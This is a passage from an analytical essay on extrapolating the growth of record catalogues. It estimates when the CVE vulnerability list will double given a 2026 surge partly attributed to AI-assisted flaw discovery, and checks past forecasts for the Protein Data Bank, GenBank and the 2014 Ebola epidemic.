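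Preliminary merger counts shrink when they become final, while counts dated by event grow as late entries arrive, so the direction of the error depends on the source. A longer fitting window reduces the effect of this error, or any other error in the last figure, on the estimated growth rate.

An ordinary official series can change in many other ways, and the merger data are an example. The FTC counted 2,006 transactions in fiscal 2025 from 3,851 filings, because both companies usually file. Excluding some duplicates and the transactions that the agencies had no power to investigate further reduces the total to 1,944. The minimum size of a reportable deal, which the FTC adjusts every year, rose from $119.5 million to $126.4 million in February 2025, and a more demanding form took effect the same month. Companies reported 213 transactions in February and 75 in March, probably because many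 had hurried to file on the old form. A fitting window that starts in March 2025 would begin at an artificial low and make the later growth look much faster.

### What to ask before fitting a record series

- What does one record stand for, and can a single event produce several?
- Do the dates show when an event happened, when someone discovered it or when it entered the catalogue?
- How long do events usually take to arrive, and has that changed during the fitting window?
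- Did the number of people or organisations adding records change, or the amount of searching they do?
- Did the curators change a definition or a threshold, or import a large batch of old records?
- Are the latest figures preliminary while the earlier ones are final, and do copies of the earlier preliminary figures exist?
- Roughly what share of events do the records miss?

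## A worked case: when the list of known software vulnerabilities will double

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) List gives each publicly known flaw in software or hardware a numbered record. Several hundred approved organisations write the records, including software makers, open-source projects and security companies.

### The stock at the end of 2025

The CVE Program, which runs the list, has tabulated its published records for each year from 2016 to 2023. The 29 October 2026 snapshot of *Vulnerability Insights*, a statistics page from the security company Deepinfo, gives a count for every year since 1988. Adding up Deepinfo's counts gives the cumulative total.

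| Year | Additions (Deepinfo) | Stock at year end (Deepinfo) | Published records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 923 | 1,607 | |
| 2005 | 5,010 | 15,513 | |
| 2010 | 4,667 | 44,877 | |
| 2016 | 6,517 | 80,844 | 6,457 |
| 2017 | 18,113 | 98,957 | 14,644 |
| 2018 | 18,154 | 117,111 | 16,510 |
| 2019 | 18,938 | 136,049 | 17,308 |
| 2020 | 19,222 | 155,271 | 18,364 |
| 2021 | 21,950 | 177,221 | 20,161 |
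| 2022 | 26,431 | 203,652 | 25,059 |
| 2023 | 30,949 | 234,601 | 28,961 |
| 2024 | 40,704 | 275,305 | 40,009 |
| 2025 | 49,972 | 325,277 | 48,150 |

The last column uses the CVE Program's figures through 2023 and, for 2024 and 2025, those of CVE.ICU, a tracker run by the security researcher Jerry Gamblin. Deepinfo's counts are higher, apparently because they include rejected records, which are CVE numbers that an issuer has withdrawn.

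The stock without rejected records was about 309,000 at the end of 2025. YesWeHack's *Record CVE surge* (2025) reports that the 40,009 records of 2024 made up 15.32% of all records ever published, which implies a stock of about 261,000 at the end of that year, and another 48,150 were published in 2025. The estimate also fits the total of just over 325,000 that the list had reached by April 2026. Counting rejected records hardly affects the doubling time, because they raise the stock and the additions by similar proportions. The stock divided by the 2025 additions is 6.5 years with them and 6.4 without.

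The fits below use Deepinfo's series because it is the longest. The base is 325,277 records on 1 January 2026, so the target is 650,554.

### The date as it looked on 1 January 2026

The table gives two doubling dates for each window. One comes from a log-linear regression on the year-end stock. The other comes from the formula for a stock with growing additions, with their growth rate estimated by a regression on the yearly additions. Both calculations start from the actual stock on the base date. The formula also uses the rate of additions at the end of the year, which is about 53,000 a year if additions grow at 0.13 and 56,000 if they grow at 0.24.

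| Data used | Growth rate of stock | Date from the stock | Growth rate of additions | Date from current additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1999 | 0.177 | November 2029 | 0.132 | June 2030 |
| Since 2017 | 0.149 | September 2030 | 0.130 | July 2030 |
| Last three years | 0.156 | June 2030 | 0.240 | August 2029 |
| Additions stay at the 2025 level | | | 0 | July 2032 |

The regression on the whole stock is the least reliable of these. The list opened in 1999 with few older records, so the stock grew very fast for several years, and the fitted line is 30% above the actual stock at the end of 2025. Starting the forecast from the line instead of the actual stock gives June 2028. Deepinfo lists 684 records dated before 1999, and starting the fit in 1988 to include them gives May 2028.

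Annual additions nearly tripled in 2017, barely changed for three years, and then grew by an average of 21% a year from 2020 to 2025. The rate of 0.13 for the longer windows averages over these periods of fast and slow growth. The rate of 0.24 describes the latest climb, but it is estimated from three yearly figures.

Except for the one in the row with constant additions, the dates all fall within 13 months of one another. They are close because the stock grew by 14% to 18% every year from 2018 to 2025, so most windows produce a similar rate. This agreement is little evidence that the growth will continue, since every estimate depends on that assumption.

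### Bounds from past growth and from FIRST

The yearly changes in the logarithm of the stock since 2017 average 0.155, with a standard deviation of 0.023. With these values, the random-walk formula that Farmer and Lafond applied to technology costs gives a 95% interval for the doubling date from September 2029 to June 2031. The interval does not allow for a break in the series.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an association of security teams from more than 800 organisations, gave a much wider range. On 11 February 2026, FIRST (2026) forecast a median of 59,427 new records for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. Its new statistical model allowed for the jump in 2017, and its interval was lopsided because a count far above the median seemed more likely than one far below. The median forecasts for 2027 and 2028 were 51,018 and 53,289, and the upper bound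 rose to nearly 193,000 for 2028.

FIRST described this as continued growth, although both later medians are below the 2026 median. Turning the forecast into doubling dates requires assumptions about years it did not cover.

| FIRST forecast | Assumption for the missing years | Doubling date |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | About 151,000 in 2027, between the bounds for 2026 and 2028 | April 2028 |
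| Median | 53,289 a year after 2028 | January 2032 |
| Lower bound | 30,012 every year | November 2036 |

Adding up the yearly bounds may be roughly right here, since a new issuer or a new way of finding flaws tends to affect every later year. The median date is later than every date in the earlier table except the one for constant additions, because FIRST expected additions to stay close to their 2025 level.

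### What happened in 2026

The surge was small at first. In May, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) counted 20,293 records up to the end of April, about 8% more than FIRST's headline median of 59,427 for the year would imply. That median gives about 18,800 records by the end of April if it is spread over the months in the same proportions as the February forecast that Gamblin used for comparison. Gamblin reported a larger excess of 46% because the February forecast added up to only 43,757 records for the year, fewer than in 2025.

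Gamblin fitted a new model to daily data up to April and forecast 65,632 records for the year, with 5,300 to 6,200 in each remaining month. In June, FIRST raised its own forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). Monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which come from the CVE Program's own files, show that both forecasts were soon out of date.

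| Month of 2026 | New records | Gamblin's May forecast | Same month of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5,649 | | 4,028 |
| May | 6,824 | 5,326 | 3,977 |
| June | 7,815 | 5,498 | 3,672 |
| July | 9,756 | 5,761 | 3,725 |
| August | 12,252 | 5,499 | 3,498 |
| September | 14,922 | 5,736 | 4,312 |
| October | 17,001 | 5,784 | 4,235 |
| November | 17,223 | 5,593 | 3,009 |

The year's total passed FIRST's February median in early September and the revised forecast about two weeks later. It passed 100,000 in mid-November, but the exact day depends on which count is used. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had 100,222 on the afternoon of 13 November, while CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. Both counts are more than twice the total for 2025.

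By 5 December, Epoch AI had counted 109,348 records, which is still inside FIRST's interval but unlikely to stay there. At November's pace of 574 records a day, the count will pass the upper bound of 117,673 around 20 December and reach about 124,000 by the end of the year. If the tails are equal, a forecaster can expect one year in twenty to exceed the top of a 90% interval. Still, FIRST's interval is much closer to the likely outcome than the narrow interval based on past growth. Even the earliest doubling date in that narrow interval implied only about 68,000 new records in 2026.

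That is the pace needed to double by September 2029. The random-walk formula gives a higher upper limit for a single year, about 76,000, but the 2026 count had passed that too by early October.

### The date with 2026 included

Adding the 109,348 new records to the base gives about 434,600 on 5 December 2026, so the list needs another 216,000 to double. At November's pace that would take twelve and a half months, until December 2027. Refitting the regressions with an estimated 449,600 records at the end of 2026 gives later dates.

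| Method | Date on 1 January 2026 | Date with 2026 included |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the stock since 1999 | November 2029 | February 2029 |
| Regression on the stock since 2017 | September 2030 | May 2029 |
| Regression on the stock, last three years | June 2030 | September 2028 |
| Additions stay at their latest level | July 2032 | December 2027 |

In November the stock was growing at about 48% a year, three times as fast as in 2025. The regressions barely reflect this, because even the shortest gives most of its weight to years of ordinary growth. The method that assumes constant additions uses only the stock and the current pace, so its estimated doubling date went from the latest to the earliest. Its estimate is also the most sensitive to whether that pace lasts, which depends on where the extra records came from.

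### More organisations issuing records

As Poleg notes in *Software vulnerabilities published per month*, a CVE count measures reporting activity, not how insecure software is. Reporting depends partly on how many organisations can issue records. According to the CVE Program, that number rose from 24 in 2016 to 78 in 2017, and the number of records published in the year rose from 6,457 to 14,644. Volunteer organisations wrote half of the 2017 records and none of the 2016 records.

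A single busy issuer can also raise the annual total. The team that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, became an issuer in February 2024. It assigns numbers to fixes freely because, according to its policy, "any bug could be a security bug" (quoted in Jericho, 2026). Gamblin counted 4,325 records from the team that year, equal to 39% of the increase in the annual total from 2023 to 2024. Other issuers would have recorded some of those flaws anyway.

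When new issuers join, yearly additions usually rise to a higher level and stay there. The 2017 jump shows how this affects a projected doubling date. The list grew by 22% that year, to 98,957 vulnerabilities. Projecting that growth rate would have put the next doubling in June 2021, while assuming constant yearly additions would have put it in June 2023. The list actually doubled around October 2022, so the first estimate was 16 months early and the second was 8 months late.

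New issuers explain little of the 2026 surge, though. The number of issuers rose 19%, from 433 at the end of 2024 to 517 in May 2026, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). Monthly additions to the list rose fivefold between December 2024 and November 2026.

### Working through a backlog

In the first four months of 2026, most of the growth came from GitHub, which hosts code and publishes security advisories for open-source software. Gamblin found that its records rose from 785 in January to April 2025 to 4,313 a year later. GitHub had enlarged its team and was giving CVE numbers to old advisories that previously had only GitHub's own numbers. Gamblin concluded that the catalogue was covering more of the existing flaws, and expected the growth to level off once GitHub finished.

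If a backlog fully explained the surge, additions would fall once it was cleared. At the 2025 level of about 50,000 a year, the remaining 216,000 records would take more than four years to add, and the list would double in the spring of 2031. That is later than any of the regressions predicted before the surge, because they assumed that additions would keep growing.

GitHub's backlog was a good explanation in May, but it is too small to explain the later growth. It added about 900 records a month, while the monthly total for all issuers rose by 11,600 between April and November. On Epoch AI's counts, issuers or outside assessors rated 52% of the records from July to November 2026 as high or critical severity, compared with 41% in the same months of 2025, so the growth doesn't look like a backlog of minor flaws. Cornelißen reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at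 about 1.4%.

### More flaws found with AI

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to people using AI to search for flaws, according to Cornelißen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) likewise found that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and the types of flaws researchers find. The CVE Program saw an early sign in the first quarter, when issuers reserved 21,530 numbers for future records, 39% more than in the quarter before. It attributed the increase to AI-driven discovery and requests.

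The records give only partial support, because most lack information on how the flaw was found. VulnCheck credited 442 records to the AI company Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total but up steeply from the 40 that Gamblin reported in early May. The timing fits only loosely. Epoch AI links the jump to 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws on its own. But Epoch AI's monthly figures show slightly fewer records in April than in March, and the steep climb started in the summer. Researchers usually give software makers time to fix a flaw before publishing it, which could account for some of the delay.

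AI could raise the rate of additions permanently or only for a while. If AI tools keep improving, or software makers produce new code faster than anyone can check it, the high rate may continue. But many of the flaws are in old code that people are now searching thoroughly for the first time. FIRST's mid-year *Vulnerability Forecast Update* also stressed open-source projects that were getting attention for the first time. Mozilla fixed 271 old flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser after an Anthropic model found them. Each old flaw can enter the list only once, so additions would fall as the easily found ones ran out.

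The next table starts from 434,600 records on 5 December 2026 and additions of 17,223 a month.

| Additions after November 2026 | Stock reaches 650,554 |
|---|---|
| Grow by 15% a month, the average from January to November | July 2027 |
| Grow by 5% a month | September 2027 |
| Stay at 17,223 a month | December 2027 |
| Fall by 5% a month | August 2028 |
| Return at once to the 2025 level | Spring 2031 |

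The first row already looks too fast, since the daily count in November was less than 5% above October's. If additions kept falling by 8% a month, they would total about 207,000, just short of doubling the list. In practice, they would probably level off above their 2025 rate, because the list still has more issuers than before and researchers will still have the new tools. The counts for the first few months of 2027 should narrow the range considerably. If additions stay at November's level from January to March, then at the end of March the list will still need about 149,000 more records to double. A steady fall would already show in the monthly totals by then.

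## How earlier dated forecasts turned out

It will take at least another year to see which date for the CVE List was closest, but older forecasts can already be checked. Biologists have counted protein structures since the 1970s and DNA sequences since 1982, and some of them recorded forecasts of the totals.

### Dickerson's rule for protein structures

In 1978 Richard Dickerson wrote a letter about a book he was preparing with Irving Geis. It included a hand-drawn graph of the number of new protein structures that crystallographers solved each year. The number seemed to follow an exponential law,

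n = e^(0.19y)

where n is the number of new structures in a year and y is the number of years since 1960, when the first high-resolution structure appeared. The additions therefore double every ln 2 / 0.19, or 3.6 years, and summing them gives the total.

The Research Collaboratory for Structural Bioinformatics (RCSB), which runs the Protein Data Bank in the United States, checked the rule 24 years later. Its *2002 PDB News* (2002) reported that the archive held about 14,000 crystal structures at the end of 2001, compared with the 13,941 the rule predicted. For 2004, the rule predicted a total of 24,667. The table below compares the rule with the yearly counts of crystal structures in RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*.

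| End of year | Total from the rule | Crystal structures in the archive | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | about 1,200 | 287 | 4.1 times too high |
| 1993 | about 3,000 | 1,458 | 2.1 times too high |
| 2001 | 13,941 | 13,792 | 1% too high |
| 2004 | 24,667 | 24,299 | 2% too high |
| 2010 | about 77,000 | 60,391 | 28% too high |
| 2015 | about 200,000 | 101,951 | 2.0 times too high |
| 2025 | about 1.33 million | 200,520 | 6.7 times too high |

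An error of 1% after 23 years, or more than six doublings, is remarkable, but much of it was luck. Dickerson gave the growth rate to two decimal places, as 0.19. Rates of 0.185 and 0.195 both round to that figure, but the first would have predicted about 11,600 structures for 2001 and the second about 16,700. A fit to 18 years of small numbers could not have determined the rate precisely enough to narrow that range.

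In 1988 the rule would have looked like a failure, partly because the archive's records were incomplete. Dickerson estimated in 1978 that crystallographers had solved about 132 protein structures, while the archive held 42 entries. *The Protein Data Bank*, a review of the archive's position in 1995, reports that growth was linear before 1987, with scientists depositing only 15 to 25 new structures a year. Growth then became exponential so abruptly that staff had a backlog of about 800 entries by mid-1993. They cleared it by January 1994, which helps explain why the archive released 1,067 crystal structures in 1994 and only 750 in 1995.

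Between the end of 1990 and the end of 2000, the whole archive grew about 27-fold, whereas Dickerson's growth rate would have given less than sevenfold growth in a decade. *Impact of structural biologists and the Protein Data Bank* attributes the surge to five advances that arrived together, including brighter X-ray sources, cooling crystals to very low temperatures, and using bacteria to produce proteins in quantity. Journals and funders also began to require scientists to deposit their data. Dickerson could not have anticipated these particular causes in the 1978 letter, and the rule's predictions became accurate when the archive caught up with them.

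After about 2005 the growth rate fell below the rate the rule predicted and stayed there. The crystallographer Cele Abad-Zapatero reanalysed the figures in 2012 and found that growth had stayed surprisingly close to Dickerson's rule through 2005 and slowed somewhat between 2006 and 2010, according to *Trendspotting in the Protein Data Bank* (Berman, Narayanan and colleagues, 2013). The effect on doubling dates is easiest to see starting from the end of 2004, when there were 24,299 crystal structures and the rule was still accurate.

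| Crystal structures | Date at a doubling every 3.6 years | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| 48,598 | August 2008 | April 2009 |
| 97,196 | April 2012 | June 2015 |
| 194,392 | December 2015 | May 2025 |

The first doubling took 4.3 years and came eight months late. The second took 6.1 years and came more than three years late, and the third took 9.9 years and came more than nine years late. The forecaster's base, count and arithmetic were sound, and only the assumption of exponential growth was wrong.

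In *Macromolecular X-ray crystallography*, Beale (2020) judged from depositions up to about 2016 that new submissions of crystal structures appeared to be at the beginning of a decline. So far the trend looks more like a plateau. Releases averaged about 9,900 a year from 2016 to 2019 and about 9,600 from 2021 to 2025, and 2025 had the most releases since 2020. Beale also suggested that cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules without needing crystals, might be outcompeting crystallography. That suggestion has held up well, with releases of structures from all other methods rising from about 670 in 2015 to 6,300 in 2025.

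### Fitting the additions or the total

Dickerson's rule forecasts additions. An exponential fitted to the running total would have given a very inaccurate forecast, and a later forecast for membrane proteins shows how large the error would have been.

Membrane proteins sit in the outer layers of cells and are much harder to crystallise. The first high-resolution structure of one appeared in 1985. In *MP Structure Progress*, White repeated Dickerson's analysis at the same stage, 18 years after the first structure, when scientists had solved 75 unique membrane proteins. White estimated that additions were growing at a rate of 0.14 a year, a doubling time of 5.0 years, and forecast about 2,200 structures by 2025.

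White also fitted the curve m = e^(by) to the running totals, where m is the total and y is the number of years since the first structure. The fits gave b = 0.289 for Dickerson's soluble proteins and b = 0.242 for membrane proteins. White used these curves only to compare progress in the two fields, but a forecaster fitting the total would get the same curves.

| Forecast | From the additions | From the running total | Actual |
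|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal structures, end of 2001 | 13,941 | about 140,000 | 13,792 |
| Membrane proteins, 2025 | about 2,200 | about 16,000 | 2,041 in August 2026 |

Both columns of forecasts use the same 18 years of records. The curve for the total has to rise from one structure in the first year to 75 in the eighteenth, so its rate is close to ln 75 / 18, or 0.24. Like Price's curves for the abstracting journals, it is too steep because the count starts from zero.

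The actual figure for membrane proteins comes from mpstruc, the database that White's laboratory set up. It uses White's definition of a unique protein, which counts the same protein from two species twice and leaves out mutated versions. On 10 August 2026, more than seven months after the end of 2025, the total was 2,041, still 7% below the forecast for 2025. Over those 22 years the total grew at a rate of about 0.146 a year, close to White's 0.14. White's forecast did better than Dickerson's in one way, since it came close without first being wrong by a factor of four, as far as the counts at the start and end of the period can show.

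### Forecasts for the whole archive

*Introduction to protein folding for physicists* (2007) described the whole Protein Data Bank as growing exponentially, from 13 structures in 1976 to 33,782 in June 2006, and doubling about every three years. It predicted that genetic and protein data would keep growing exponentially for at least two more decades. It argued that there was room for this growth because biologists had identified fewer than two million species and there might be as many as 30 million.

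According to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* for all methods, the Protein Data Bank held 40,419 structures at the end of 2006 and 246,045 at the end of 2025. The count took 5.4 years to double after 2006. Doubling every three years would have given 3.3 million structures by the end of 2025, 13 times the actual count.

The first source of error was the thirty-year window, which began with 13 structures and included the rapid growth of the 1990s. Growth during 2006 alone already implied a doubling time of four years. The assumption of exponential growth added to the error. The supply of unstudied proteins was enormous, but it did not determine how fast structures were solved. *The role of structural bioinformatics resources*, a review from 2013, says that scientists had picked much of the "low-hanging fruit" and that large projects had moved on to more complex targets. It describes recent growth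 as "more or less linear".

At about the same time, Berman and colleagues used the rate of increase since 2000 to project that the archive would grow from 85,000 structures in 2012 to 134,000 by the end of 2017. The total was 136,161, so their forecast was 1.6% too low. The table compares it with two simpler forecasts from the same starting point.

| Method, starting from the end of 2012 | End of 2017 | End of 2025 |
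|---|---|---|
| Exponential at the average rate since 2000 | 186,000 | 638,000 |
| Berman and colleagues | 134,000 | |
| Additions stay at the 2012 level | 130,000 | 200,000 |
| Actual total | 136,161 | 246,045 |

Berman and colleagues used the same years of data as the exponential forecast in the first row, but they did better because they also saw that yearly deposits had been rising, and not by a constant percentage. Their forecast covered only five years and a 1.5-fold increase, though, and even a forecast that assumed constant yearly additions was within 5% over that period. By 2025 the constant-additions forecast was 19% too low. Linear growth was therefore too pessimistic as a forecast, and the exponential was far too optimistic.

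The best fit so far is a quadratic in the supplement to a 2021 paper on protein binding, *Mining the Protein Data Bank to improve prediction*. It noted that yearly depositions had grown roughly linearly since 1992, by 461 structures a year, and fitted the total with

N = 237(year − 1992)² − 466(year − 1992) + 2,523

The formula gives 245,238 for 2025, 0.3% below the actual total. The paper did not present the formula as a forecast, and five years is less than half of the archive's current doubling time. If the formula keeps holding, the total at the end of 2025 will double around the middle of 2039. The doubling would come at the start of 2036 if the 2025 growth rate continued, and at the start of 2041 if additions stayed constant.

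### GenBank's 18 months

GenBank, the US government's public archive of DNA sequences, measures its size in bases, the letters of the genetic code. For years its release notes included a line about growth. According to the October 2007 notes, the number of bases had doubled about every 18 months since 1982.

This was correct as a description of the past. GenBank (2002) published yearly totals starting from 680,338 bases in 1982. The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs the archive, reported 44.6 billion bases for December 2004 in its *Release Notes For GenBank Release 145* (2004), and later reported 132.1 billion for October 2011. The October 2007 total lay between those two figures, so the average doubling time from 1982 to October 2007 was between 17 and 19 months.

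The 18-month doubling time was a poor guide to the next doubling. Projected forward from October 2007, it implied more than sixfold growth by October 2011. The total actually took nearly seven years, from December 2004 to October 2011, to triple.

| Period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| 1982 to 2001 | 16 |
| December 2001 to December 2004 | 24 |
| December 2004 to October 2011 | 52 |
| October 2011 to June 2019 | 70 |
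| June 2019 to August 2023 | 19 |
| August 2023 to October 2026 | 18 |

The sentence stayed true for so long because the window always started in 1982. Once the window covered 25 years of growth, a slowdown barely changed the average.

Growth then sped up again. NCBI's *GenBank release 257* (2023) gives 2.11 trillion bases for August 2023. The October 2026 release has 9.38 trillion, according to the news page that opens with NCBI's *Introducing the dbGaP Study Registration System* (2026). For the past seven years the old figure of 18 months has been about right. A forecaster in 2019 who fitted the previous 15 years, a long period in which growth looked steady, would have expected the next doubling to take about five years, but it took about a year and a half.

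GenBank's recent growth has come mostly from longer sequences. Between August 2023 and October 2026, the number of records rose only from 246 million to 270 million, while the average record grew from about 8,600 bases to about 34,800. At the growth rates over that period, the number of bases doubles in 18 months and the number of records in 24 years, so a forecast of when GenBank will double needs to specify whether it counts bases or records.

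These figures also cover only what NCBI calls traditional records. NCBI separately lists sequences from whole-genome shotgun projects, in which laboratories read a genome in random fragments. Those came to 55.0 trillion bases in October 2026, almost six times as many as the traditional records. Across all categories, GenBank grew from 25.1 to 65.4 trillion bases between August 2023 and October 2026, a doubling time of about 27 months. The announcement of the October release opens with a total of 60.07 trillion, which is the previous release's figure and less than the sum of the parts listed under it. A forecaster who used that total would get a doubling time of 30 months.

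### The Ebola projections of September 2014

In the autumn of 2014, two teams published projections for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa that assumed control efforts would not change. The World Health Organization's Ebola response team used cases up to 14 September to estimate doubling times for three countries and projected each country's case total to 2 November, seven weeks later.

| Country | Doubling time (days) | Projected cases by 2 November | Reported cases by 2 November |
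|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 15.7 | 5,740 | 1,731 |
| Liberia | 23.6 | 9,890 | 6,525 |
| Sierra Leone | 30.2 | 5,000 | 4,759 |

The projection for Sierra Leone was 5% above the reported total, while Liberia's was 1.5 times the reported total and Guinea's was 3.3 times. The reported totals include suspected cases and the projections did not, so the real errors were somewhat larger. The errors increased with the number of doublings the forecast covered, from 1.6 in Sierra Leone to 3.1 in Guinea, which had the fastest estimated growth.

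In September 2014, the CDC estimated that Ebola cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. It projected that, without additional interventions or changes in behaviour, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported ones. They had reported about 19,000 by then, and the whole epidemic ended with about 28,600.

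It would be unfair to call this an error of a factor of 29, because the forecast's condition did not hold. Governments and aid organisations opened treatment units and sent out burial teams, and families changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. The CDC also published a scenario in which the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or similarly safe settings by late December. The actual outcome was between the two scenarios.

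Over 120 days, cases double eight times if the doubling time is 15 days and six times if it is 20, so the CDC's own range for Liberia allows a fourfold difference in the headline number. The conditional forecast may have been right or several times too high, and no later count can settle which. Later counts could have contradicted the seven-week projections, but they did not contradict the one for Sierra Leone, where cases were still climbing steeply in early November.

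### Scoring every year instead of the remembered ones

These forecasts are remembered for particular reasons, so they don't show how often an ordinary extrapolation comes out right. RCSB PDB wrote about Dickerson's letter in 2002 because a reader had noticed that the archive was within 57 structures of the rule in March 2001. Nobody seems to have written a news item in 1988, when the rule was four times too high. The 1960 forecast for world population is famous for its absurdity, and the 1986 projection of AIDS cases for its importance to public health.

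The Protein Data Bank's yearly table allows a fairer test, because the forecasting rule can be fixed before looking at any result. For the end of each year from 1981 to 2015, the first forecast converts the whole archive's growth over the previous five years to a doubling time. The second divides the total by that year's additions, which assumes that additions stay constant. The test compares both forecasts with how long the total took to double. It stops at 2015 because later year-end totals had not doubled by the end of 2025. Here are the results for every sixth year.

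| Forecast made at the end of | Doubling time from five-year growth (years) | From constant additions (years) | Actual (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| 1991 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 1997 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| 2009 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2015 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 8.9 |

Of the 35 forecasts based on five-year growth, 27 were too early and 8 were too late. Only three were within 15% of the actual doubling time, and the typical error was about a third. The eight late forecasts all come from 1986 to 1993, just before or during the surge. From 1994 on, every forecast was too early.

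By contrast, 32 of the 35 forecasts from constant additions were too late. For every year from 1995 to 2015, the actual doubling time lay between the two forecasts. Together they therefore give a useful rough range for a mature catalogue whose additions are rising by less than a constant percentage. The range would not have helped in the years from 1986 to 1993, when both dates were too late, and the CVE List may have been in the same situation at the start of 2026.

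The 35 forecasts are far from independent, because neighbouring ones share four of their five years of data and much of the period they predict. The 22 forecasts in a row since 1994 that gave too early a date are therefore closer to one long slowdown than to 22 separate failures. The forecasts also use today's table, which can differ from the counts available at the time. The archive's CD-ROM for 1 January 2002 contained 16,972 structures, while the current table gives 16,393 for the end of 2001. The difference is probably mostly theoretical models, which the archive moved to a separate directory later in 2002.

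Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts for 53 technologies are the broadest systematic test among the works discussed here. Their long-range forecasts tended to be too optimistic, like most of those for the Protein Data Bank. Both cases favour successes, since Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had fallen significantly, and the Protein Data Bank has survived for half a century. Catalogues that were abandoned after someone forecast their growth rarely leave a yearly table behind, so forecasts of a doubling that never happened are mostly missing from this evidence.
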